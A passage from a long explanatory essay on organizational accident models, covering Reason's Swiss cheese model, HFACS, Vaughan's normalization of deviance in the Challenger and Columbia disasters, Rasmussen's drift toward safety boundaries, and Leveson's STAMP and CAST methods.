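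Rob Lee, who ran Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s. The name was in general use by March 2000, when Reason presented the model to doctors in *Human error*, a short article in the *British Medical Journal*. In the model, each defence is a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm follows only when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Active failures make some of the holes, usually short-lived ones. Latent conditions make longer-lasting holes, such as alarms that nobody trusts, and also produce the fatigue and time pressure that lead to active failures. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many people swat, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

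He explained in the text where the holes come from, but the drawing showed only slices, holes and an arrow. It left out the 1997 triangle, so nothing in it indicated that one decision in the organization might have made holes in several slices at once.

### Four barriers and one cost cut

A simple calculation shows how much this omission matters. Suppose four barriers stand between a hazard and an accident. Normally, each fails 10 percent of the times it is needed, independently of the others. But for 5 percent of the time, cost cuts reduce maintenance, training and supervision all at once, and each barrier then fails half the times it is needed.

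Averaged over the whole period, each barrier fails 12 percent of the time:

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.12

An analyst who knows only this average, and who assumes that the barriers are independent, will multiply it by itself:

0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.0002

That is one accident in about 4,800 occasions. But the barriers are independent only once it is settled whether the cost cut is in force, so the correct calculation treats the two situations separately:

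0.95 × 0.10⁴ + 0.05 × 0.50⁴ = 0.000095 + 0.003125 ≈ 0.0032

The actual rate is one accident in about 310 occasions, roughly 16 times what the analyst expected. About 97 percent of these accidents happen during the 5 percent of the time when the cost cut is in force.

The analyst would also expect a fifth barrier of the same kind to remove almost nine-tenths of the risk, but it would remove only half. If the staff halved every barrier's failure rate in ordinary times, the risk would fall by less than 3 percent. If the company never made the cost cut, the risk would fall to about a thirtieth of its level. Yet an investigator arriving after the accident would find four failures in four departments, and could easily write a separate recommendation for each.

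These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how badly the cost cut damages the barriers. If it had raised their failure rate only to 20 percent, the analyst's estimate would have been too low by a factor of about 1.4, which hardly matters. So a shared organizational cause can dominate the risk, but someone has to show that a particular budget cut weakened several defences, and by how much. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, thinks that barriers are often less independent than they look. On his account, major accidents happen because barriers the company was counting on were not in place, and rarely because of extraordinary bad luck. The absence of those barriers usually traces back to a small number of organizational causes.

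### A checklist for investigators

Accident investigators can do little with Reason's cheese model unless they know what the holes represent. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) complained that Reason's theory "never defines what the 'holes in the cheese' really are". To define them, they examined more than 300 naval aviation accidents, then refined their list with data from other military services and civil aviation. The resulting system, known as HFACS, has 17 categories on four levels.

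| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Organizational influences | Resource management; organizational climate; operational process |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; poor crew coordination; lack of personal readiness |
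| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations |

The investigator starts at the bottom of the table with what the crew did and works up, asking at each level what made the finding below it more likely. Shappell and Wiegmann give an example that starts at the top. A service short of money cuts training and flying hours. Supervisors then have to give difficult missions to pilots who are out of practice. The pilots coordinate badly in the cockpit, and someone makes a fatal error.

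The checklist mainly helps by prompting investigators to ask questions they might otherwise miss. In January 1982 an Air Florida jet took off from Washington in icing conditions with too little thrust and fell into the Potomac River. The first officer had said repeatedly that the engine instruments looked wrong, and the captain had dismissed his concerns. The HFACS category "planned inappropriate operations" covers bad crew pairings, such as a domineering captain with a timid first officer, so an investigator using HFACS would also ask who had put these two together. Shappell and Wiegmann note that the official report did not specifically address this. They think somebody should have looked into the pairing, but they don't claim that it caused the crash.

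HFACS is narrower than Reason's model, on which it is based. Reason's fifth element, defences, appears in the HFACS diagram but has no categories, so an investigator can fill in the whole list without recording that a warning light was missing. The list also has no level above the organization for the regulator who approved the training programme or the legislature that set the regulator's budget, though Reason had named regulators among the people who create latent failures. The organizational level is also the vaguest of the four. Most people would agree on whether a pilot skipped a checklist item, but "organizational climate" covers structure, policies and culture, and two competent investigators may well interpret it differently.

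### What people see in the picture

Reason's Swiss cheese drawing became far more popular than his others. At one conference, six speakers in a row showed it. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) wondered whether they all understood it the same way. He handed out a questionnaire at a congress on quality in health care and posted it online. He showed people the drawing with its labels hidden and asked them to tick every interpretation they agreed with, then analysed the answers of the 85 who said they knew the model quite well or very well.

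On average, respondents agreed with his reading of the Swiss cheese model on 15.3 of 23 items, while random answers would have matched it on 11.5. Nearly nine in ten saw that plugging a hole makes the system safer, but only 32 percent thought that adding a slice would. Fewer than half recognized the arrow as the path from a hazard to a patient's injury. Only 31 percent identified an active failure as one of the holes, and only 20 percent agreed that a hole could represent an unsafe act. Respondents who called themselves very familiar with the model did no better than those who were only quite familiar.

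These percentages are limited evidence because the respondents were volunteers, nobody had established that the questionnaire was reliable or valid, and Perneger alone had decided which answers fitted the model, although he moved two items out of the scoring after other experts disagreed. Someone who ticked "a weakness in defences" for a hole may not have bothered to tick "an unsafe act" as well. But the result about active failures fits the history of the drawing. Unsafe acts had their own plane in 1990, but by 2000 they had become holes, with nothing in the picture to distinguish them from the others. Perneger suggested that the picture had become too simple to be effective, and that the 1995 and 1997 versions were more realistic.

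### Is it only dominoes again?

Critics have mostly targeted Reason's Swiss cheese picture from 2000. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel classed it as a "complex linear" model, meaning that it adds latent conditions to unsafe acts along a single line instead of showing how causes act on one another. Leveson wrote, more harshly, that Reason had reinvented Heinrich's dominoes with slices of cheese. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (2023) repeats Hollnagel's label. Like Leveson, *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) groups the cheese with the dominoes, calling them the two well-known chain-of-events models.

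Hopkins answers that the comparison with dominoes confuses two meanings of "cause". The fall of the first domino in a row is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, a failed barrier is necessary for the accident but far from sufficient, since the next barrier will normally hold. Hopkins also rejects Leveson's claims that the model assumes a single root cause and overlooks weaknesses that are years old. Latent conditions are by definition old weaknesses, and the 1997 version clearly allows for many of them. Larouzee and Le Coze point out a smaller error by Leveson, who wrote that the model treats the operator's unsafe act as the final event, when the final event is the accident.

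Hopkins was writing for a volume in Reason's honour, but he is right about the dominoes. The *Herald*'s timetable made a capsize more likely but not inevitable, whereas a falling domino always knocks over the next. Part of Leveson's criticism still holds, however. She also objected that the model treats the barriers as independent and leaves it partly to chance whether the holes line up. Hopkins replies that dependence between barriers is "not the fault of the model". This is a fair defence of the 1997 version, in which one organizational weakness can create several holes, but a poor defence of the picture that most people use. Anyone who takes its separate slices at face value will make the same mistake as the analyst who multiplied the averages. The picture also cannot show how a run of safe years might lead managers to trim the next budget. Reason wrote a good deal about feedback to managers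 in his 1990 paper, but little of it appears in the Swiss cheese picture.

Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, argued that Reason's model inherits from Newton the assumption that a large effect needs an equally large cause, whereas disasters can grow out of small, banal events in normal work. Hopkins points out that Newton's third law doesn't imply this. A light pull on a trigger can kill a man. Reason's model doesn't require a large cause either, and it can include one as banal as a missing light on a bridge.

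Larouzee and Le Coze add that commercial interests may sharpen these disputes. Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy with clients such as British Airways, and rival models also help to sell consulting. This may explain the tone of the disputes, but it doesn't affect who is right. Larouzee and Le Coze argue more persuasively that the model was useful because it gave engineers, managers and regulators a picture they could all discuss, and led many of them to look beyond the individual. They think a vague picture may serve this purpose better than an exact one.

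Reason largely agreed. In 2006 he and two colleagues conceded that the Swiss cheese model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", and added that Reason had never meant it as a scientific model on that level. After any accident, an investigator can find some defences that failed and call the failures holes. This is acceptable in a tool for organizing a search, but nobody can cite the model as evidence that managers contributed to a particular accident, because it would have fitted just as well if they had not.

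The older claim about pathogens is easier to test than the Swiss cheese model, which no accident could ever count against. In 1990 Reason wrote that the comparison with pathogens would fail if investigators could recognize latent failures only in hindsight. To test it, researchers would have to agree on a general set of warning signs, measure them in many different systems, and show that they went with a greater liability to accidents. Shell funded an attempt in the late 1980s called Tripod, in which Reason worked with psychologists at Leiden University on a list of "general failure types" that a company could look for before anything went wrong. If sites that scored badly on such a list had no more accidents than sites that scored well, that would count against the claim about pathogens.

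## How warning signs become accepted

NASA had known for more than eight years about the weak point that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986, whereas Reason's latent conditions lie unnoticed until something triggers them. Engineers had measured it, argued about it and repeatedly judged it an acceptable risk. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how they came to that judgement. Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat evidence that departs from its expectations as normal.

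### The O-ring record

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in steel segments and sealed each joint between segments with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger disaster, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

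In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch when it should have tightened. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed, and one of them, Leon Ray, recommended a redesign. In 1980 NASA listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle but which had a backup, the second ring. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that this ring might not seal once the motor passed 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Marshall stopped counting the second ring as a backup in December 1982.

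After the second shuttle mission, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the worst damage they would ever find on a primary ring in that type of joint. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports erosion on 14 of the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last. Erosion became more frequent, occurring on five of the first 14 flights and nine of the final ten. In January 1985, after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past a primary ring and reached the second. That July, after a different joint had lost its primary seal, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, put a "launch constraint" on later flights, then waived it six times in a row.

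### The night before launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that the rings would not seal in such cold. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, reconstructs the teleconference that followed, which linked 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which it had flight experience.

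Thiokol's engineers could point to the damage from the cold launch of January 1985, but they had not done tests to show how erosion varied with temperature. "I had no data to quantify it," said Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who objected most strongly. Mulloy repeated Thiokol's own earlier reasons for thinking the joint safe and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. A senior vice president told them to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. The managers voted without the engineers and withdrew their objection to launching. When the call resumed, a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people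 aboard died.

The Rogers Commission concluded that the most senior officials had not known about the launch constraint, the waivers or Thiokol's objections, and very probably would not have launched if they had. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell their superiors or act promptly. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The report also had a chapter on schedule pressure, and the press took all this to mean that managers had knowingly taken a chance to launch on time.

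The commission's findings were more mixed than that. It also wrote that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appeared to have believed the erosion was a critical risk. If so, they weren't knowingly taking a critical risk. The commission even observed that NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they called acceptable as the damage mounted. Vaughan therefore disagreed with the commission mostly about what the managers had believed during this time.

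### From misconduct to mistake

Vaughan began studying NASA expecting to find misconduct. In 1983 she had published a theory that competition and scarcity push organizations to break rules, their structure gives them opportunities, and regulators fail to deter them. She wanted a case from outside the corporate world, and NASA seemed ideal. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how she took the three most controversial violations in the commission's report and checked them against NASA's procedures, because rule-breaking was her test of misconduct. In the 13th month of the project, she discovered that all three actions had followed the rules, and she abandoned her hypothesis.

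Vaughan had been misled because she did not know how NASA used terms such as "waiver". Commission members used "waive" to mean "ignore", and were angry that Mulloy had waived a constraint six times. At NASA, a launch constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception made after that review. Feynman had been astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster charts. Vaughan found them in the charts for other shuttle parts too, and a 1981 document explained their use. NASA regarded the shuttle as inherently risky, so before each flight its engineers had to decide whether they could accept the risks that remained after all their precautions. Even Boisjoly's 1985 warning of "catastrophe" used an official category, which NASA had also assigned to more than 700 other parts.

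Vaughan could check such things because the commission had collected so much evidence. She had access to over 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the interviewees never testified in public. She also obtained the engineering risk assessments for every launch, and in 1992 she interviewed the five key NASA managers for four to eight hours each. The commission had only a few months and relied on its investigators' briefings. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those who had favoured it.

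One of Vaughan's corrections to the Rogers Commission is weaker than she suggests. She says the commission misrepresented a 1977 memo by Ray as condemning the joint's design, when he had written that making "no change" to it was unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the joint describes that memo correctly. It also quotes a 1979 memo, which Ray wrote for his superior to sign, calling Thiokol's position on the adequacy of the joint "completely unacceptable", so Ray had clearly objected strongly. Her case is stronger when she points out that Ray then joined a team that implemented design changes and came to regard the boosters as an acceptable risk. Boisjoly had accepted them too. He told the commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, meaning conditions within past experience.

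Vaughan concluded that the accident was a mistake and not misconduct, because she looked for broken rules and found none. That wouldn't satisfy someone who also counts a breach of duty as misconduct, since a manager can neglect a duty while following every rule.

### How a danger signal becomes a precedent

When Vaughan put the booster decisions in chronological order, she found the same five steps recurring:

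1. Inspectors find something after a flight that the design did not predict, such as a burned O-ring, and engineers treat it as a sign of danger.
2. NASA formally acknowledges the problem. The launch constraint of July 1985 was an acknowledgement of this kind.
3. Engineers review the evidence. After the cold launch of January 1985, they noted that the erosion of the primary ring was within their experience, that the second ring was undamaged, and that such cold was unlikely to return to Florida.
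4. Managers and engineers formally accept the risk and sign for it.
5. The next flight succeeds, and its success becomes a reason to accept similar damage next time.

The first acceptance of erosion did the most harm because it changed the standard for judging later damage. The original design allowed for no erosion, but engineers calculated how much a ring could erode and still seal, and then judged later damage against that figure. When worse erosion did no harm, they widened the range they considered safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this body of experience to an elastic waistband. A booster manager said after the accident that NASA had come to expect erosion, so it "was no longer considered an anomaly".

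A successful flight is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the joint had one chance in 25 of destroying the shuttle on each flight. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38 percent. Even if the chance were one in ten, the probability would be about 8 percent. *Challenger*'s last flight was the programme's 25th, so the 24 earlier flights could not show that the joint was safe, and almost none of them took place in cold weather. Vaughan stresses that the engineers also had calculations and tests, so she rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which the player knows there is a bullet.

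This process is hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering while it is happening. Engineers who fly an experimental vehicle have to analyse unexpected results and decide which ones to accept. NASA did this for parts all over the shuttle, and most of those decisions did not end in disaster. The Columbia board offers a criterion that someone could apply before an accident. In its view, the engineers "understood what was happening, but they never understood why". By that standard, a team that can't explain an anomaly has no basis for treating a safe flight as proof that the next one will be safe.

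### Three conditions that keep it going

Vaughan's explanation of why this went on for years has three parts, and she thought none was sufficient alone.

The first is how the work group made its own culture, which she called the production of culture. Unexpected results were normal on the shuttle, so one more did not stand out. The signals were also mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by several without any. Some looked weak, such as damage that engineers attributed to freak weather. Others became so frequent that they seemed routine. Engineers came to accept the damage themselves, without managers imposing that view. Those who opposed the *Challenger* launch had judged the joint safe to fly in earlier charts.

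This group worked within a wider culture of production. When the shuttle programme began, the White House and Congress cut NASA's budget and made efficiency the measure of success, and NASA's leaders responded by speeding up the launch schedule. Vaughan argues that engineers did not find this strange because their profession trains them to expect tight budgets, deadlines and a chain of command. A booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because if the parachutes failed, NASA lost expensive boosters that it wanted to reuse, whereas with the joints "we were just eroding O-rings".

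Vaughan called the third condition structural secrecy: the division of labour and the hierarchy keep information from people who need it, without anyone meaning to hide it. NASA reviewed every flight at four levels. At the lowest, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the material had been cut to two pages, covered in ten minutes, and the doubts were no longer included. NASA's own safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority. Outside safety panels were independent, but they visited rarely and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers already considered serious.

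Vaughan found all three conditions when she reconstructed the teleconference, and she summed up the cause of the disaster as "conformity, not deviance". Engineers lacked good temperature data partly because NASA had long considered the joint acceptable and so gave the tests low priority. Participants followed the habits of the formal reviews, in which an argument needed numbers. Engineers normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but this time they had to show that it was unsafe, with evidence that nobody had collected. Those who still disagreed left the decision to their managers, as they usually did.

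### Columbia

Vaughan ended her 1996 book by warning that NASA was again cutting budgets and fighting for money. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a history much like that of the O-rings. The design did not allow for foam striking the shuttle, but foam had come off so often that NASA treated the damage as a maintenance problem. Foam from the bipod ramp, a part of the tank, had broken away on about a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower classification than earlier ones and twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, the second time until after *Columbia*'s flight.

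Engineers learned of the strike on *Columbia* the day after launch and asked for pictures of the wing. Managers cancelled one request because it had not gone through the proper channels, and told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage. Boeing's engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the impact was 400 times outside the model's validated limits. A manager then condensed their analysis into a short spoken briefing that left out the doubts about it.

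The board said that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident as the External Tank foam". It traced the organizational causes to the compromises made to get the shuttle approved and to the years of tight resources, shifting priorities and schedule pressure that followed. It also blamed NASA for treating an experimental vehicle as routine, relying on past success instead of testing, and letting internal barriers stifle safety information and dissent. An informal chain of command had also developed outside the rules.

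The board considered better procedures and grounding the shuttle, but chose instead to change who controlled the shuttle's technology. It wanted an independent technical authority, rather than the managers responsible for cost and schedule, to set technical requirements and decide on any waivers. One model was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. NASA had taken a smaller step after *Challenger* by creating a central safety office, but safety staff at its centers still got most of their money from the programmes they were checking. Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that the Rogers Commission had not named NASA's culture or the budget decisions of Congress and the White House among the causes, so nobody was under pressure to change them.

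The board's findings are good evidence that the pattern recurred, but they are not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer. However, the first board member to remark on "echoes" of *Challenger* was Sally Ride, an astronaut who had also served on the Rogers Commission. Normalization had gone further before the second accident, since the booster engineers had written a series of memos expressing growing worry and the board found nothing similar about the foam.

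### Pressure, power and excuses

One could explain the teleconference without mentioning culture. In this account, a customer complained about a delay, a contractor that depended on the customer gave way, and engineers who feared their bosses kept quiet. Some of the engineers later testified that management's authority had intimidated them. The Columbia board leaned toward this kind of explanation, writing that the obstacles the Columbia engineers faced were political and organizational as well as matters of interpretation.

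Vaughan answers that her theory already includes schedule pressure, as the culture of production, and that it worked by shaping what people saw as normal. If managers had simply put the schedule ahead of safety, they would seldom have delayed a launch. NASA delayed launches so often that the press mocked it. It had put off *Challenger*'s last flight three times and the one before it seven times, and the same booster engineers had once obtained a two-month delay. This is strong evidence that NASA would stop for a danger it recognized, but weaker evidence on whether the schedule influenced which dangers it recognized. The example of the manager who worried about his parachutes suggests that money did, and Vaughan would agree. The teleconference itself remains in dispute, where several people clearly did see a danger and lost the argument to people with more power.

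Boisjoly, who had fought the launch and lost, made the sharpest complaint. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the participants, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He thought her theory left him no capacity to act. The complaint applies just as well to managers who had a choice. Stanley Reinartz, who ran the shuttle projects office at Marshall, confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he himself had decided not to take Thiokol's concerns to the next level, although his deputy had thought the programme manager in Houston should hear of them. Structural secrecy explains why senior officials knew so little about the joint in general, but it does much less to explain why they weren't told of Thiokol's concerns that evening, when one telephone call would have been enough.

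None of the other participants disputed Vaughan's interpretation, which gives it some support, but they had little reason to object because it cleared them of misconduct. Vaughan defends her account by arguing that blame would not have made the next flight safer, because new people in the same jobs would have faced the same pressures. After *Challenger*, NASA transferred or retired the managers involved, and seventeen years later their successors made a similar mistake. The Columbia board accepted Vaughan's argument but insisted that individuals are always responsible for their actions. These positions are compatible, because an organization can make a bad decision likely and still leave someone free to make a better one.

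### A term that spread

"Normalization of deviance" has since become a common phrase in safety training, often with a different meaning. Southern Utah University's safety handout *Normalized Deviance* defines it as workers repeatedly getting away with departures from established procedures. Sedlar and colleagues likewise describe people who depart from standard procedures, suffer no harm and lose their sense of risk. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Threat* lists normalization of deviance, production pressure and complacency as threats to a company's defences.

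Vaughan's main finding was that NASA's people had followed their procedures. The hardware deviated from its designers' predictions, and only outsiders saw the decisions as deviant. The two meanings of deviance lead to different remedies. If workers are cutting corners, a company can enforce the rules or fix the ones that nobody can follow. Stricter enforcement at NASA would have produced the same waivers. Vaughan is partly responsible for the confusion between the two meanings, because she suggested that the process could also help explain real misconduct, and applied the idea to failing marriages and to social workers who overlook abuse in foster families.

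The review by Sedlar and colleagues shows how widely the term has spread. They searched four databases in 2021, found 147 papers, and kept 33 on safety in high-risk industries, leaving out those that discussed only the shuttle. They identified seven recurring themes, including production pressure, leadership, culture and the absence of bad consequences. The papers describe hospital staff who disconnect a patient's monitors early to free the operating room, and train drivers who spend so much of a journey under caution signals that the signals stop meaning much to them. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Only three healthcare papers discussed people growing used to risk, compared with eight of the nine on process industries such as oil and chemicals.

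These figures reflect what authors chose to write about, so they don't measure how often normalization happens or how many accidents it causes. One researcher coded all the papers, most of which were conceptual or relied on second-hand data. Sedlar and colleagues call their model preliminary and untested.

Dillon and colleagues tried to measure how warning signs become accepted by counting the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions. The number fell in the years before each disaster, and they suspected that people had stopped reporting familiar problems. But the count would also have fallen if engineers had been fixing the faults, so researchers would need to check whether the anomalies that disappeared from the reports were still occurring.

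## Safety as a problem of control

NASA's engineers accepted a little more damage after each safe flight. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) argued that something similar happens wherever organizations compete, whether or not anyone sees a warning sign. People at every level keep adjusting their work to save money and effort, and they seldom know how close it is to becoming unsafe.

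Rasmussen and his colleagues at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory reached this view by studying progressively higher levels of the organization. They began by designing control and safety systems for industrial plants. Because of what they found in accident records, they went on to study operators and their displays, then the managers who organize the operators' work, and finally the laws that influence the managers. A different academic discipline studied each level, and too few people studied how one level affects the next, so Rasmussen decided to treat them all as a single control system.

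### Pressure toward the boundary

At the top of this system, a government passes laws. Regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules, companies turn the rules into policies, managers turn the policies into plans, and staff carry out the plans. The hazardous process, such as a chemical reaction or a moving ship, is at the bottom. Instructions pass down the hierarchy, and reports on what actually happens should pass back up. The levels change at different speeds. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed rules, while the technology kept changing.

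Rules and plans always leave people some choice in how they work. Rasmussen pictured these choices as a space with three boundaries. The company goes broke beyond one, the workload becomes intolerable beyond another, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. People move within the space as they try different ways of working. Managers push them away from the financial boundary by demanding efficiency, and they push themselves away from the workload boundary by looking for easier methods. Both pressures move them toward the safety boundary. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while it continues.

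Backup protections make the safety boundary hard to see. If a plant has several defences, a worker who skips one usually notices no ill effect, because the others still hold. How much one person can safely skip therefore depends on what people in other departments have already skipped. With the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, some people made the ship less stable by adding equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers, while others sent it to an unsuitable berth and hurried the crew. Each was trying to save money in one part of the business, and none could easily see how their decisions combined.

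This led Rasmussen to doubt the usual remedy of adding a safety margin, because people tend to adapt to it and use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

The model is qualitative, so nobody can use it to calculate how far a plant is from the boundary. The evidence that organizations migrate toward accidents came largely from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Like Turner's cases, these reports leave out the companies that stayed safe. Safety campaigns and regulators push against the migration, but nobody can tell from the model whether they will stop it.

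Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung also devised a diagram for accident analysis, the AcciMap. One example covers an accident in which a truck slid into a ditch and spilled oil into a drinking water supply. The lowest of the diagram's six levels shows the equipment and surroundings, such as the narrow road and a boulder beside it. The next shows what happened and what people did, including the truck's speed and the rupture of its tank. The levels above these cover the transport company's planning, local government, regulators, and national policy and budgets. Arrows connect decisions to the conditions they helped create, so a reader can trace the arrows from the road maintenance budget to the ruptured tank. An arrow shows only that the analyst thinks one thing contributed to another, not how much it contributed.

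Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* extends the idea of migration into what he calls drift into failure. His main example is an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. A motor tilted the plane's horizontal tail by turning a long screw inside a nut, and the nut's thread had worn away for lack of grease. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing this type of assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months, which for this airline meant about 2,550 hours.

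Each extension was a small step from the one before and saved time and money that the airline could measure immediately. Dekker stresses that the committees and regulators meant to protect the system took part in the drift. He also doubts that incident reports could have revealed it. Mechanics greased the screw at night through small access panels, and one routinely wore a head lamp. They had no reason to report this because they always did the job this way.

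Drift does not explain the whole case, however. The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled service, and may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. If so, someone also missed the greasing or did it poorly, even though the extended schedule still required it.

### An accident without a failure

Rasmussen wanted analysts to treat safety as a control task, and Nancy Leveson worked out in detail how they could. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she objected that Rasmussen's diagrams still connected events in chains and gave little attention to how engineers design a system. She called her model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

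One of her examples is an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. One day, when the catalyst was already in the reactor but the flow of cooling water had only just begun to increase, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. The cooling water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through a relief valve.

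The computer and the valves had worked as specified. Leveson therefore looks for the cause in a missing safety constraint, a limit that must hold to keep the system out of a hazardous state. Here, water had to be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst entered the reactor. The programmers could have enforced this by making the computer always open the water valve first, but nobody had told them to.

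In STAMP, a controller is any person, organization or device that enforces constraints on something else. A control action is what the controller does to enforce them, such as opening a valve, giving an order or passing a law. Feedback is the information the controller receives about the result. The controller also needs a process model, which is its picture of what it controls, including the current state and the ways that state can change. This model may be in a manager's mind or in a computer's program and data.

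Leveson adopts the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of it, and be able to find out what state it is in. The captain of the *Herald* met the first two conditions, but his model of the ship was wrong and he had no feedback about its doors.

She thinks wrong process models are the most common source of accidents in which parts interact badly. In 1995 a pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer because his chart used that letter for a nearby radio beacon. In the computer's database, "R" stood for a beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned toward the mountains and crashed.

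In her later book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

1. Nobody takes an action that safety requires. On the *Herald*, nobody closed the doors.
2. Someone takes an action that creates a hazard. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the pumps that were replacing the lost cooling water.
3. The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. At Three Mile Island, about two hours passed before anyone closed the valve that stopped the leak.
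4. The action stops too soon or continues too long. The computer in England stopped increasing the cooling water before there was enough.

This view also separates safety from reliability. A part's reliability is the probability that it will do what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Engineers can test a single valve for reliability, but to judge whether it is safe they need to know what it is connected to, because the same valve may be harmless in one plant and deadly in another. A system can also be safe but unreliable, like a gas heater that keeps going out but shuts off the gas each time.

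More reliable parts would not have prevented the reactor accident, and Perrow had already warned that backups can make a system less safe. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control software. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. Dulac and colleagues note that people can also be reliable but unsafe, as when employees consistently meet a production target while making the plant more dangerous.

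Together, all the controllers form the safety control structure. Leveson draws it as two hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it. The two have to exchange information, because designers make assumptions that may later stop being true. Engineers who worked on early pacemakers assumed the patient would be an adult lying quietly while a doctor programmed the device. Doctors later gave pacemakers to children, so the engineers had to review the safety analysis.

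Controllers can also fail together when each is doing its own job. At one steelworks, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working. The transport department and the furnace department each waited for the other to repair it.

### CAST and STPA

STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen. To investigate a particular accident, an analyst uses CAST, or Causal Analysis based on STAMP. The procedure in *Engineering a Safer World* comes down to these steps:

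1. Identify the hazard that led to the loss, and the constraints that should have controlled it.
2. Draw the safety control structure that was supposed to enforce those constraints.
3. Establish the events that led to the loss.
4. Work out why the physical equipment and its safeguards did not contain the hazard.
5. Move up the structure one controller at a time. For each, find out its responsibilities, what it did, what it believed, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.
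6. Examine how the controllers communicated and coordinated with one another.
7. Trace how the structure changed, and especially how it weakened, in the years before the accident.
8. Recommend changes.

The fifth step does most to bring in organizational causes, because the analyst puts the same questions to a minister as to an operator.

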